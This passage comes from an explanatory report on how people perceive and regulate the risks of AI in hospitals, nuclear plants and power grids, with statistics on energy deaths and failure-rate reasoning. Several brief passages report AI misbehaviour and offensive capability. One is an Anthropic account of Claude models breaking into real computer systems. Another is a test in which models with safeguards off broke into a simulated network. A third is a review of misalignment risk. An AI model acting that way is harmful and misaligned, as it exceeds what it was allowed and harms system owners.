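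Lack of control is on those scales, and it fits the evidence better than catastrophe does. Nearly three-quarters of hospital patients wanted doctors to make the final decision even when AI was just as accurate. A patient can argue with a doctor but may feel she has no such influence over a program. The sickest patients, who have the least control over their own situation, were the most negative about AI.

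Medical AI could also cause harm on a larger scale than patients seem to imagine. A careless radiologist endangers her own patients, but a fault in widely used software could affect every hospital that has installed it. After such a failure, people might see medical AI as a single hazard rather than a series of private encounters, and "dread" could then describe their attitude better. None of the experiments described here used the full dread scales, so they offer only indirect evidence that dread isn't why patients want a human present.

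### Chatbots at home

Many people who say they want a human beside medical AI also consult AI without one. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 20 per cent of Americans had used AI tools for medical advice, although only 3 per cent would rely on AI alone to read a scan. Landrum and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that "hundreds of millions of people" ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions each week. OpenAI benefits from reporting a large number, and "wellness" may include recipes and exercise plans, but even a fraction of that number would be a lot of use.

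Reis and colleagues saw a small version of the same contrast, with participants less willing to follow AI's advice but about as curious to try it. At the end of their second experiment, participants could save a link to the service that had supposedly written the answers. About 19 per cent did so when they thought the answers came from a doctor, 19 per cent when they thought they came from an AI and 23 per cent when they thought they came from both. The differences were not statistically significant.

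This behaviour isn't necessarily inconsistent. A chatbot user can ask her own questions at midnight, describe whatever she thinks is special about her case, and ignore the answer or see a doctor in the morning. This gives her much of the control and personal attention she might miss if a hospital's AI read her scan. If she does see the doctor, she also isn't relying on AI alone.

Some people may not want a human beside medical AI. Landrum and colleagues found that participants who were more sceptical of medicine, and more confident in managing their own health, rated the AI nurse as more competent. The correlation was weak (0.18), and there was none for ChatGPT. Earlier research has found that people with this outlook are more likely to delay or avoid seeing a doctor, so they may be the least likely to have a human check what the AI tells them.

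## Does perceived risk track actual risk?

People are fairly good at judging which of two familiar dangers kills more often, but they badly misjudge how many people each one kills. Nobody can yet check their judgement of AI in reactors and control rooms this way, because its failure rate there is unknown. Failure rates are better documented for some medical uses.

### Strokes, tornadoes and smallpox

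Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) ran the classic test in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*. They arranged 41 causes of death from American statistics in 106 pairs. The causes ranged from smallpox, which killed nobody, to heart disease. The participants were 111 people who answered an advertisement in a student newspaper and 77 members of the League of Women Voters. For each pair, they said which cause was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American in the next year, and how many times more likely.

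Participants could generally tell which of two causes of death was more common when it killed at least twice as many people as the other. When the numbers were closer, they often chose wrongly. Strokes killed 85 per cent more people than all accidents combined, but only 20 per cent of the students knew that strokes killed more. On average, the students thought accidents killed 25 times as many people as strokes. Most students also thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, which in fact killed about 20 times as many.

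Even people who correctly chose the more common cause of death could badly misjudge how much more common it was. Nearly every student knew that car accidents killed more people than diabetes, but their average estimate was 356 times as many, when the actual figure was 1.4 times.

Nobody in the country had died of smallpox since 1949, whereas the smallpox vaccine still killed a few people each year. About three-quarters of the students nevertheless thought smallpox killed more Americans than the vaccine did, so people can evidently keep overestimating a risk after it has gone.

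Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. People also seemed to overestimate deaths from dramatic causes, such as tornadoes and homicide, and to underestimate deaths from less dramatic ones, such as asthma and diabetes. The researchers suspected that news coverage contributed, since the newspapers they studied reported homicide 9.6 times as often as suicide, though suicide killed more people.

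The first bias may just be sensible guessing. Someone who only vaguely knows how many people die of botulism will guess too high, because they will pick a number closer to the number for a typical cause of death.

The evidence for the second bias is weaker than its fame suggests. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, points out that the original researchers never tested it statistically. He compared the judged and actual rankings of 22 dramatic and 17 undramatic causes of death in the original data and in later German and Swiss studies. The media gave too much attention to dramatic deaths in all three countries, but only the original American participants reliably overestimated how common they were. The combined data favoured no difference in how people judged dramatic and undramatic causes. Further analysis suggested that people estimate how common a cause of death is from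 cases among people they know, rather than from the news.

The later samples were small, with 45 people in Germany and 85 in Switzerland. Comparing rankings also misses some mistakes, because a person can greatly overestimate tornado deaths and still rank tornadoes correctly. But the results cast doubt on the common claim that news coverage determines which dangers people overestimate.

Perceived risk may track actual risk less closely for AI in infrastructure than for familiar dangers such as stroke. Most people know someone who has had a stroke, but hardly anyone knows a person harmed by AI in a power plant or control room, so people may have to judge that risk from news reports and their imagination.

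### Deaths per unit of electricity

Coal kills more people than nuclear power partly because the world burns so much of it. A fair comparison therefore divides each source's deaths by the electricity it produces. Our World in Data's *Death rates from energy production per TWh* (2026) does this for the main sources. One terawatt-hour (TWh) is roughly what 187,000 Europeans use in a year.

| Source | Deaths per TWh |
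|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | 18.4 |
| Natural gas | 2.8 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

At these rates, powering a town of 187,000 people entirely with coal would cause about 25 deaths a year, compared with about one every 30 years with nuclear power.

Air pollution causes most of the deaths from fossil fuels. Our World in Data takes its estimates of these deaths from a 2007 study by Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson, which was based on European conditions. The estimates are probably too low for countries with dirtier plants and too high for plants that have since installed better filters.

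The nuclear figure depends on how analysts count the deaths from two accidents. The current rate is an assumed 433 deaths from Chernobyl in 1986 plus 2,314 from Fukushima in 2011, divided by about 97,000 TWh of nuclear electricity. The Chernobyl figure includes the deaths of workers and firefighters and a high estimate of fatal thyroid cancers. It leaves out other cancers that low doses of radiation may have caused across Europe, which would be too few to detect among the millions of cancers that occur anyway.

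Other assumptions give higher rates. An older version of Our World in Data's comparison counted 4,000 deaths from Chernobyl, based on World Health Organization estimates, and 574 from Fukushima. Over the same 97,000 TWh, these figures would give a rate of about 0.05. In 2006 two British scientists, Ian Fairlie and David Sumner, predicted 30,000 to 60,000 cancer deaths from Chernobyl. Even 60,000 deaths would raise the nuclear rate to only about 0.64, less than a quarter of the rate for gas and about a fortieth of the rate for coal. Wind and solar would then be clearly safer than nuclear power, but fossil fuels would still be the most dangerous.

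The Japanese government has attributed only one of the 2,314 Fukushima deaths to radiation, that of a worker with lung cancer. The others resulted from the stress and disruption of the evacuation, and many of the victims were old or already ill. The evacuation therefore accounts for more than four-fifths of the deaths in the current nuclear figure.

Without the accident, officials would have had no reason to move anyone, and in the first days they didn't know how much radioactive material would escape. So the reactors are at least partly to blame for those deaths, though some people would blame an excessive fear of radiation instead. Fear can add to a hazard's actual risk, whether or not the fear is reasonable. A scare about medical AI could do the same if it led people to miss cancer screening.

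### Is a death count the right measure?

Even measuring risk by deaths requires choosing what to divide them by. Slovic gives the example of American coal mining, where accidental deaths per million tons of coal fell between 1950 and 1970 while deaths per thousand miners rose. A mine owner could correctly say that mining had become safer, and a miner could correctly say that it had become more dangerous.

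A death count also gives the death of a child from thyroid cancer the same weight as that of a 90-year-old evacuee, although the child loses far more years of life. It leaves out people who survive but lose their homes, such as the nearly 50,000 residents of Pripyat, the town next to the Chernobyl plant.

People who defend the public's way of judging risk argue that catastrophe, consent and fairness are real features of a hazard. An accident that empties a town destroys jobs, friendships and institutions that would survive the same number of scattered deaths. A surgeon who operates without consent wrongs the patient even if the operation succeeds. By the same reasoning, a company may wrong its neighbours by exposing them to a risk they have refused, however small. If a village bears the risk of a plant whose electricity goes to a distant city, the villagers can reasonably object even when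 the total risk is low.

The argument against giving these features extra weight is that doing so can lead to more deaths. Suppose a government can afford only one of two projects. One removes a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an accident that would kill a thousand people, which saves an average of one life a year. The other reduces air pollution and saves three. If the government counts each death in a disaster as four ordinary deaths, it will choose to prevent the accident. The result will be an average of two extra deaths a year, and nobody will campaign on the victims' behalf because nobody will know who they were.

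Dread may lead to safety spending that saves fewer lives than it could. In 1996, Tammy Tengs and John Graham examined 185 American life-saving measures and estimated that spending the same money on the most cost-effective ones would save about 60,000 more lives a year. Dread can't explain all of the difference, since lobbying, habit and poor information also affect government spending.

Both sides have a point, but concerns about catastrophe, consent and fairness apply to other energy sources too. People who live downwind of a coal plant have rarely agreed to breathe its smoke, and they may get none of its electricity. Nearly all the deaths in hydropower's figure come from one disaster, the 1975 failure of China's Banqiao dam, which by some estimates killed about 171,000 people. Someone who gives extra weight to catastrophe should therefore worry about dams as well as reactors.

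Analysts can avoid hiding value judgements by reporting expected deaths, the worst case and who bears the risk separately. People can then decide how many extra deaths they would accept to avoid a catastrophe.

### What a year without failures proves

These measures are of little use for AI in reactors because there is no substantial record of failures to count. Statisticians can still calculate how much evidence of safety a record without failures provides.

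Suppose that AI has the same chance *p* of causing a serious failure at each reactor each year, and that a failure at one reactor doesn't affect the chance of a failure at another. The chance of getting through *n* reactor-years without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the usual 95 per cent standard, the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5 per cent of the time:

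(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If all 94 American power reactors ran for a year without a serious failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3/94, or about 3 per cent per reactor per year. This is weak reassurance, because at a rate of 3.2 per cent the fleet would average three serious failures a year but still have none in about one year in 20.

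To show that the failure rate is below 1 per 10,000 reactor-years, the industry would need about 30,000 reactor-years without a failure, which would take the American fleet about 320 years. All the world's power reactors have operated for only about 20,000 reactor-years since the 1950s. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 47,000 reactor-years.

The true failure rate could be far below the upper bound, even one in a million, and the first clean year would look the same. Someone who fears AI in reactors and someone who thinks it is perfectly safe could therefore both cite that year, but it would be weak evidence for either view.

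The record also has to come from the same system doing the same job. Years of trouble-free document searches wouldn't show that AI can safely move control rods. If a company replaces its model with a new version, the old record becomes weaker evidence, and AI developers now release new models every few months.

Medical software can build a track record much faster than software in nuclear plants. A large hospital network can use AI to read 30,000 scans in a few months, and doctors will eventually discover many of the mistakes because the patients return with symptoms. Nuclear engineers have far fewer cases to learn from, and each failure could be much more serious.

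### One model at every plant

The calculation assumes that reactors fail independently, which is unlikely if they all use the same AI. Suppose the AI has a hidden fault that appears only when a common type of sensor gets a software update. None of the 94 reactors has a problem until the update arrives, and then all of them do. Their year without failures would have been closer to one observation than to 94, and one observation without a failure is compatible with a failure rate as high as 95 per cent.

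The truth would probably lie between the two extremes, because plants have different equipment, staff and weather. A formula from survey statistics gives a rough estimate of how much information the plants provide together. If *r* is the correlation between failures at any two plants, *n* plants are equivalent to about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 94 reactors are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and the upper bound on the yearly failure rate rises from 3 per cent to roughly 30 per cent.

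Ordinary software has already failed this way. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers within hours, including many at hospitals and airlines. Years of normal operation had given their owners little warning.

A shared fault can also make the consequences worse. When one power plant shuts down unexpectedly, others can usually make up the lost electricity, but if the same fault shuts down many plants at once, the grid loses that backup too.

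Engineers can reduce the danger without knowing exactly how often AI fails. Suppose that it makes a dangerous mistake at 3 per cent of reactors each year, but a separate protection system stops all but 1 in 10,000 of those mistakes from causing damage. About three in a million reactors would then have a damaging accident each year. This estimate holds only if the protection system is independent of the AI. If both use the same faulty sensors, they could fail together.

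### Incident databases and the news

Researchers often use incident databases to study how often AI causes harm in general. The best known is the AI Incident Database, a non-profit project that has collected reports of harm and near misses since November 2020. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), counts more than 1,200 incidents in the database, 279 of them added between January 2025 and the report's publication that October.

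That increase doesn't show that AI is becoming more dangerous. The number of incidents in such a database is roughly the product of three things:

recorded incidents = uses of AI × failures per use × share of failures reported in the news

If people used AI three times as much, each use became half as likely to cause harm, and journalists reported twice as large a share of the failures, the number of recorded incidents would triple. A graph of incidents would look alarming even though each use of AI had become safer. The database doesn't record how often people use each kind of AI, which researchers would need to know to calculate a failure rate.

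Hoffmann warns that the database depends on journalists, so it overrepresents incidents that attract attention or relate to current debates. It is likely to miss more ordinary harm, such as damage from a system that works as intended but doesn't suit its setting. One of the report's main conclusions is that more capable models have not been much more likely to cause harm. This may be true, but it is based on the same news-based incidents, so it could partly reflect which failures journalists choose to cover.

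The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that also uses media reports. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts these reports into 14 themes, including cyberattacks, child safety and health, and tracks each theme's share of coverage over time. This is sensible because it treats the data as a record of media attention. A falling share for health could mean that medical AI has improved, or only that journalists have become more interested in fake videos.

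In 2024 Kevin Paeth and colleagues, some of them editors of the AI Incident Database, reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that some uncertainty in incident reports is unavoidable. Editors often have to decide whether several events count as one incident, and whether AI caused the harm at all.

A company can miss incidents even when it searches its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real computer systems, and reports that the first search found only three of them.

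Incident databases can show that a type of failure is possible and how it happened, which may be enough for an engineer designing a safeguard. But they are particularly unhelpful for judging whether the public worries too much about AI. If news coverage affects both the number of recorded incidents and the level of public concern, the two can rise together even when the actual risk stays the same.

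### Where alarm has some support

Controlled tests avoid this problem because the researchers know how many attempts there were. One test in late 2026 gave people good reason to worry about attackers using AI. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organisation, reports that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help. AISI staff had given the network strong defences and had not deliberately left a way in.

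Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while an older OpenAI model failed every time. Applying the reasoning behind the rule of three to successes, we can be 95 per cent confident that a model that succeeds 12 times out of 12 has a success rate of at least 78 per cent on the test network.

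That figure applies only to this network under these conditions. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, nobody was defending the network during the attack, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the testers intended. The test also involved a company network rather than the equipment that controls a grid or a reactor. The result doesn't show that a member of the public could use these models to cause a blackout.

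The speed of the improvement is still worrying. AISI reported the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network only in April 2026. The institute spent five months building the harder network, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Specialists underestimated AI in this case, and the many Americans who told ABC News's pollsters that they saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems look reasonable by comparison.

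Anthropic had concluded that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which is when AI acts against its developers' intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October by the non-profit evaluator METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm. They thought the company's evidence was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

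If the risk is low because today's AI models have limited capabilities, it may not stay low, since models are improving quickly. Someone who thinks today's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe and someone who worries about next year's could both be judging the risk correctly.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as "relatively lightweight" and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, although METR says the company removed nothing and the conclusions didn't change. The review covers Anthropic's models in general rather than the AI a hospital or utility might install.

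### Nuclear plants, grids and medicine

People fear nuclear power more than its death toll warrants. Americans rated it among the riskiest of 30 hazards in 1978 and 2013, but coal kills several hundred times as many people for the same amount of electricity. The fear is more reasonable if extra weight is given to whether a risk could be catastrophic, whether people consented to it and whether it is shared fairly, but no calculation can settle how much weight these factors deserve.

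Nobody can test whether people fear AI in nuclear plants too much or too little, because no representative survey has measured the perceived risk and no operating record is long enough to measure the actual risk. Experts generally see less risk in AI than the public does, but they have no record of AI failures in reactors to consult either.

The risk of using AI in the grid's control room also can't be judged yet. Participants in Ofgem's workshops had no view on whether it made a power failure more or less likely, and no good failure rate was available to inform them. They were right that losing power can kill. Texas officials attributed 246 deaths, most of them from the cold, to the winter storm of February 2021, when millions of homes lost electricity. There is better evidence for worrying about attackers using AI against utilities than about the utilities' own AI.

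The answer is firmer in medicine, but only for particular uses. In breast cancer screening, the Swedish trial found that radiologists working with AI detected more cancers without raising more false alarms. A woman who refuses AI-supported screening because she thinks it is less accurate is therefore overestimating the risk.

Some people probably worry too little about medical advice from chatbots at home. In the experiment Digital Health Insights described, people rated AI's medical answers as more trustworthy than doctors' even when the AI was wrong. A person who follows a wrong answer at home may have nobody to correct it. But we can't say how large the danger is without a count of how often people are harmed this way. We would also need such counts for AI that adjusts an insulin pump or warns of sepsis, because a good record in mammography is almost no evidence of safety in either use.

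## Does dread lead to regulation?

Dread has probably influenced some decisions about nuclear power, but it explains little of what governments have done about AI in infrastructure. In 2025 and 2026, American and European authorities mostly left the rules for such AI unchanged, postponed them or loosened them, while polls showed that most Americans wanted more protection.

According to the claim that dread leads to regulation, an accident or a campaign frightens people, they ask for rules, and politicians who want their votes supply them. The strictest rules would then apply to whatever people dread most, even if other hazards do more harm. The early hazard surveys support only the link between dread and wanting rules, and the 2013 replication weakened the evidence even for that.

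A full test has to show that governments acted because people were afraid. This is difficult because engineers usually also learn something from an accident that frightens voters, and either the fear or the lesson could lead to the same rule.

### Cascades and vicious circles

People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, a mental shortcut called the availability heuristic. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) argued that, because of this shortcut, one alarming claim can lead to a law. In a process they called an availability cascade, repeating the claim makes it come to mind more easily and seem more plausible, so more people repeat it.

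Part of the process is sensible learning from others. Suppose the residents of a town meet to decide whether a buried chemical is dangerous. Each has a private hunch that is right two times out of three, and they speak in turn. If the first two speakers both think it is dangerous, a third whose own hunch is "safe" should still agree with them, because two hunches outweigh one. Everyone after her is in the same position, so no further hunches come out. (If the first two disagree, their hunches cancel out and the process starts again.) The chance that the meeting settles on the wrong answer is

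(1/3)² ÷ [(1/3)² + (2/3)²] = 20 per cent

A secret ballot of a hundred residents would almost never give the wrong result. Nobody at the meeting reasoned badly, and Kuran and Sunstein stress that joining such a cascade is not irrational.

The other part is social pressure. A councillor who privately doubts the danger may vote for an expensive clean-up because opposing it would look callous. Kuran and Sunstein call people who deliberately try to start a cascade "availability entrepreneurs". Environmental groups use disasters such as Three Mile Island for this purpose, and companies that want to limit lawsuits use huge damages awards.

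One of Kuran and Sunstein's main examples is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built around an old chemical dump. Protests there in 1978 led to an evacuation, and in 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law on cleaning up toxic waste. Kuran and Sunstein treat the case as a costly mistake. Later state research found no clear rise in cancer overall, but it did find more birth defects than expected, so the residents' fears had some basis.

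The example shows why the theory is hard to test. Justified alarm spreads in the same way as unjustified alarm, and Kuran and Sunstein say that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. As with social amplification, calling a cascade harmful requires an independent estimate of the risk. Kuran and Sunstein's main cases are also alarms that governments acted on, so they can't show how many alarms led to nothing.

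Stephen Breyer, an American judge who later joined the Supreme Court, put more of the blame on government in his 1993 book *Breaking the Vicious Circle*. He described a circle in which public fear, Congress's reactions to it and regulators' cautious guesses about uncertain science make one another worse. One result is that agencies spend enormous sums removing the last tenth of a risk.

His best-known example was a case he had heard as a judge, over a waste dump in a New Hampshire swamp where no children played. The parties had cleaned up most of the site and were disputing a final $9.3 million of work. That work would have raised the number of days a year on which a child could safely eat small amounts of the soil from 70 to 245.

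Breyer wanted a small group of experienced civil servants to set priorities across agencies. His critics replied that this would take decisions about acceptable risk away from the people who bear it. His example also involves lawyers and statutes more than frightened voters. The economists Kip Viscusi and James Hamilton provide better evidence of political pressure. They found in 1999 that Superfund officials chose stricter clean-ups where more local people voted. Turnout doesn't measure dread, but the finding supports the idea that officials respond to people who might punish them.

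### The price of a year of life

In *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, Tengs and colleagues (1995) collected published economic analyses of 587 American measures. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved. If rules were set according to harm, the cost of saving a year of life should be roughly similar from one hazard to another.

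| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Medicine | $19,000 |
| Preventing injuries | $48,000 |
| Controlling toxins | $2,800,000 |
| All 587 measures | $42,000 |

The median medical measure would save about 147 years of life for what it costs the median toxin measure to save one. We would expect this pattern if dread influenced spending, because many toxins are invisible and cause cancer, which people dread.

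The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling and the economist Frank Ackerman objected to how opponents of regulation used these figures. They pointed out that many of the environmental measures in the data were proposals that the government never put into effect. If regulators rejected a proposal because it cost too much, they showed restraint rather than panic.

Heinzerling also criticised discounting, which gives future benefits less weight than present ones. At a rate of 5 per cent a year, a year of life saved 20 years from now counts for only 38 per cent as much as one saved today. Cancers take decades to develop, so discounting makes toxin control look worse than measures that prevent car crashes. Counting only deaths also undervalues toxin control, because cleaner air and water prevent illness and protect wildlife too.

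These objections reduce the gap by an unknown amount, but they are unlikely to close it, because it is more than a hundredfold. The remaining gap may not come from dread. Regulators know much less about low doses of a chemical than about seat belts, and cautious assumptions can make a rule expensive even when the public has never heard of it.

### American reactors after Three Mile Island

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued no new operating licences for almost a year. It then ordered changes to operator training, control rooms, instruments and emergency plans across the industry. Reactors finished after the accident cost far more than earlier ones.

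The cost of building nuclear plants had been climbing for years before the Three Mile Island accident, so the fear that followed it can't explain the whole increase. The energy analyst Charles Komanoff calculated in 1981 that the cost of building a kilowatt of nuclear capacity rose by 142 per cent between 1971 and 1978, after inflation, compared with 68 per cent for coal. He attributed much of the increase to stricter safety rules. Regulators introduced those rules before the accident, as engineers discovered problems in the growing number of reactors.

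Researchers still dispute how much of the later increase came from regulation. In 2020, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led by Jessika Trancik found that 72 per cent of the rise in American reactor costs between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, such as engineering and supervision, rather than materials and equipment. This doesn't settle the dispute, because engineering costs rise both when engineers have to redesign half-built plants to satisfy new rules, as they often did, and when poor management wastes their time. High interest rates also made every delay more expensive.

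French reactor costs rose much less in the same years, although the French public had heard about the same accident. France built many copies of a few designs through one state-owned utility. The way a country builds reactors therefore seems to affect their cost a great deal, regardless of public fear.

Even the rules that clearly followed from the accident are weak evidence that dread leads to regulation. Operators' mistakes had made the accident worse, so a regulator who felt no fear would also have ordered better training and clearer control rooms.

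### Germany and Italy after Fukushima

Germany is a better test because the Fukushima accident happened in another country and revealed little about German reactors. In autumn 2010, Angela Merkel's government had extended their operating lives by an average of 12 years. Within days of the accident in March 2011, it ordered the oldest reactors shut down. The government's own Reactor Safety Commission then reported that German plants were better protected against flooding and loss of power than Fukushima, but in June parliament voted to close them all by the end of 2022. The last three closed in April 2023, a few months late because of the gas crisis.

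The economist Jan Goebel and colleagues compared surveys from Germany, Switzerland and Britain before and after the accident. Germans became significantly more worried about the environment, and support for the Green party rose. In Switzerland and Britain, support for green parties rose only among people living near reactors. The worry in Germany later eased, especially among people close to the oldest plants, and the researchers attributed this partly to the closures. In Germany, most of the steps from dread to regulation appear in the expected order, with an accident followed by worry, a shift in votes and a change of policy.

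But Merkel's decision largely restored an earlier plan. A government of Social Democrats and Greens had passed a phase-out law in 2002, after decades of protest, and Merkel had only just reversed it. Britain went ahead with plans for new reactors after the same accident. Fear after Fukushima probably prompted Germany to act in 2011, but an organised movement and an existing plan help explain why it could act so quickly.

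In a referendum in June 2011, soon after the Fukushima accident, about 94 per cent of Italians who voted rejected the government's plan to return to nuclear power. Italy had shut its last reactors after an earlier referendum, held soon after Chernobyl.

Campaigners had gathered signatures for the 2011 referendum before Fukushima, though, so the accident didn't cause the vote. The accident may have helped raise turnout to about 55 per cent, above the 50 per cent needed for a valid result. The ballot also asked about water privatisation and a law shielding Prime Minister Silvio Berlusconi from trial, which would have attracted some voters anyway.

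### Deaths from closing reactors

Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly power plant records to estimate the consequences of Germany's nuclear phase-out. They used a statistical model to predict how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. In a 2019 version, they estimated that the phase-out caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution and cost a total of $12 billion a year. In the version published in 2022, they lowered the cost estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths.

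We can compare the 1,100 deaths a year with the deaths from accidents that the closures might have prevented. The world's reactors have had two accidents with large releases, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, Germany's 17 reactors would have one about every 590 years. Even if each one killed 60,000 people, the highest of the Chernobyl predictions mentioned earlier, the average would be about 100 deaths a year.

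Both estimates in this comparison have weaknesses. The pollution deaths are estimated with a formula linking dirty air to mortality, and nobody can identify the individual victims. Keeping the reactors open might also have slowed investment in wind and solar power, in which case the reactors would have replaced less coal than modeled. The accident figure leaves out evacuated towns and nuclear waste. Someone who gives those enough weight can still defend the phase-out, but not by claiming that it saved lives in these years.

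After the Fukushima disaster, Japan shut down all its reactors and imported fossil fuels instead, and electricity prices rose by up to 38 per cent in some regions. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that the higher prices led people to use less electricity, which increased deaths in very cold weather. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with 28 per cent of the population. If the rest of the country had the same rate of extra deaths, the total would be about 4,600, roughly twice the 2,314 deaths that Japan has linked to the disaster.

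The government was also urging people to save electricity at the time, so price may not be the only reason they turned down the heating. We also can't attribute all of these deaths to dread. Fukushima had shown that Japan's safety rules were inadequate, and even a calm regulator might have closed similar plants until it had better rules.

### Europe's AI Act

The European Union (EU) has the most ambitious rules for AI in grids and hospitals, but the main ones do not apply yet. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that supply high-risk AI to manage its dangers, keep records and make human oversight possible. AI safety components in the electricity supply are high-risk because they are on the law's list of sensitive uses. AI in a medical device is high-risk if an outside body has to assess the product and the AI is either a safety component or the device itself.

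The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed these requirements. The rules for the listed uses will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that these uses include critical infrastructure. The rules for AI in medical devices will apply from August 2028 instead of August 2027.

The regulation's stated reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, so companies would have faced unnecessary costs. It also states that the changes do not reduce protection. But when the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it presented the change as part of a programme to strengthen competitiveness and reduce burdens on business. Euronews (2025) described the package as a plan to simplify the EU's "sweeping digital regulations".

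The delay may have a lasting effect because it gives companies more time to qualify for an exemption for older products. If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply, it can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly.

The new law also defines "safety component" more narrowly. Software that a company intends only for efficiency, convenience or automation no longer counts as having a safety function. It can still be a safety component if its failure would endanger people, so whether the law covers an AI that reroutes power to save money depends on what a failure would do.

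The same regulation tightened other rules by banning AI systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or sexual images of children. Its text refers to an "urgent need" for the ban. These systems had identifiable victims, whereas the harm from AI in a European control room was still hypothetical.

### Reactors that run themselves

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has not written special rules for AI. In June 2023, it began reviewing its regulations and more than 500 guides to see whether they were adequate for AI. Its report, published in October 2024, judged them "generally sufficient" but identified some areas that might need more guidance. According to NEI Magazine, one gap is in the guides on radiation safety, which imply that only certified professionals may perform certain tasks. This could be a problem if plant operators want a language model to do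 part of the work.

In February 2025, an NRC official said the agency was still considering what evidence a company should have to provide that its AI was safe enough, according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025). The NRC's November 2026 public account of this work listed no new AI regulation.

The NRC has meanwhile proposed to make it easier to run small reactors without people on site. Its *Proposed Part 57* covers microreactors and other reactors with similarly limited hazards. Companies could design them for remote or autonomous operation and build them in populated areas. The NRC would rely on targeted inspections instead of full-time inspectors. Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator might oversee a fleet.

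The NRC expects the rule to save the agency and industry between $3.76 billion and $11.84 billion, and projects that construction permits and operating licences could take as little as 6 to 12 months. Autonomous operation doesn't require a learned model, because ordinary automatic controls could handle much of it. But the proposal would remove some of the human presence that reassures people about AI.

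The pressure for faster licensing came from the president and Congress. A May 2025 presidential order, which the NRC quotes, states that the agency's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety". In October 2026, the agency completed a rule that lets companies reuse safety evidence from government reactor projects. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) calls it the first major reactor rule change completed under that order.

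If dread determined the rules, we would least expect them to loosen for nuclear power. Officials don't even seem worried about frightening names. The NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the agency is replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications, under a presidential order of 29 September.

### Data centres and control rooms

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes binding reliability standards for the grid in the United States and much of Canada. Its recent action on AI has mainly concerned data centres' electricity use. Large computing facilities can disconnect from the grid within moments of a disturbance and then reconnect together, which makes it harder for operators to keep voltage and frequency steady. In July 2024, data centres in Virginia that were drawing about 1,500 megawatts disconnected this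 way after a fault on a power line.

In May 2026, NERC issued its most serious kind of alert about such loads. Grid companies had until 3 August to answer 30 questions about what they had done in response, according to NYSRC (2026), New York State's reliability council. The American Public Power Association reports that NERC also plans to bring the facilities under mandatory standards. The proposed threshold is at least 20 megawatts of demand, according to EEPower's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability*. Mali (2026) told grid operators in *Reliability Compliance Update* that the standards project was under way by September.

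NERC has taken a gentler approach to AI in the control room. It published a white paper on using AI in real-time operations, which the American Public Power Association summarised for its members. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, sent to the US Department of Energy, focused on how AI could help reliability. Control rooms that use AI are still subject to general standards on cybersecurity and operator training.

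The tougher approach to data centres came as voters were turning against them, but the timing was probably more a coincidence than a response to voters. NERC is concerned about voltage, whereas residents complain about bills, water and noise. The Virginia incident also happened long before the local votes of November 2026.

### Software that advises doctors

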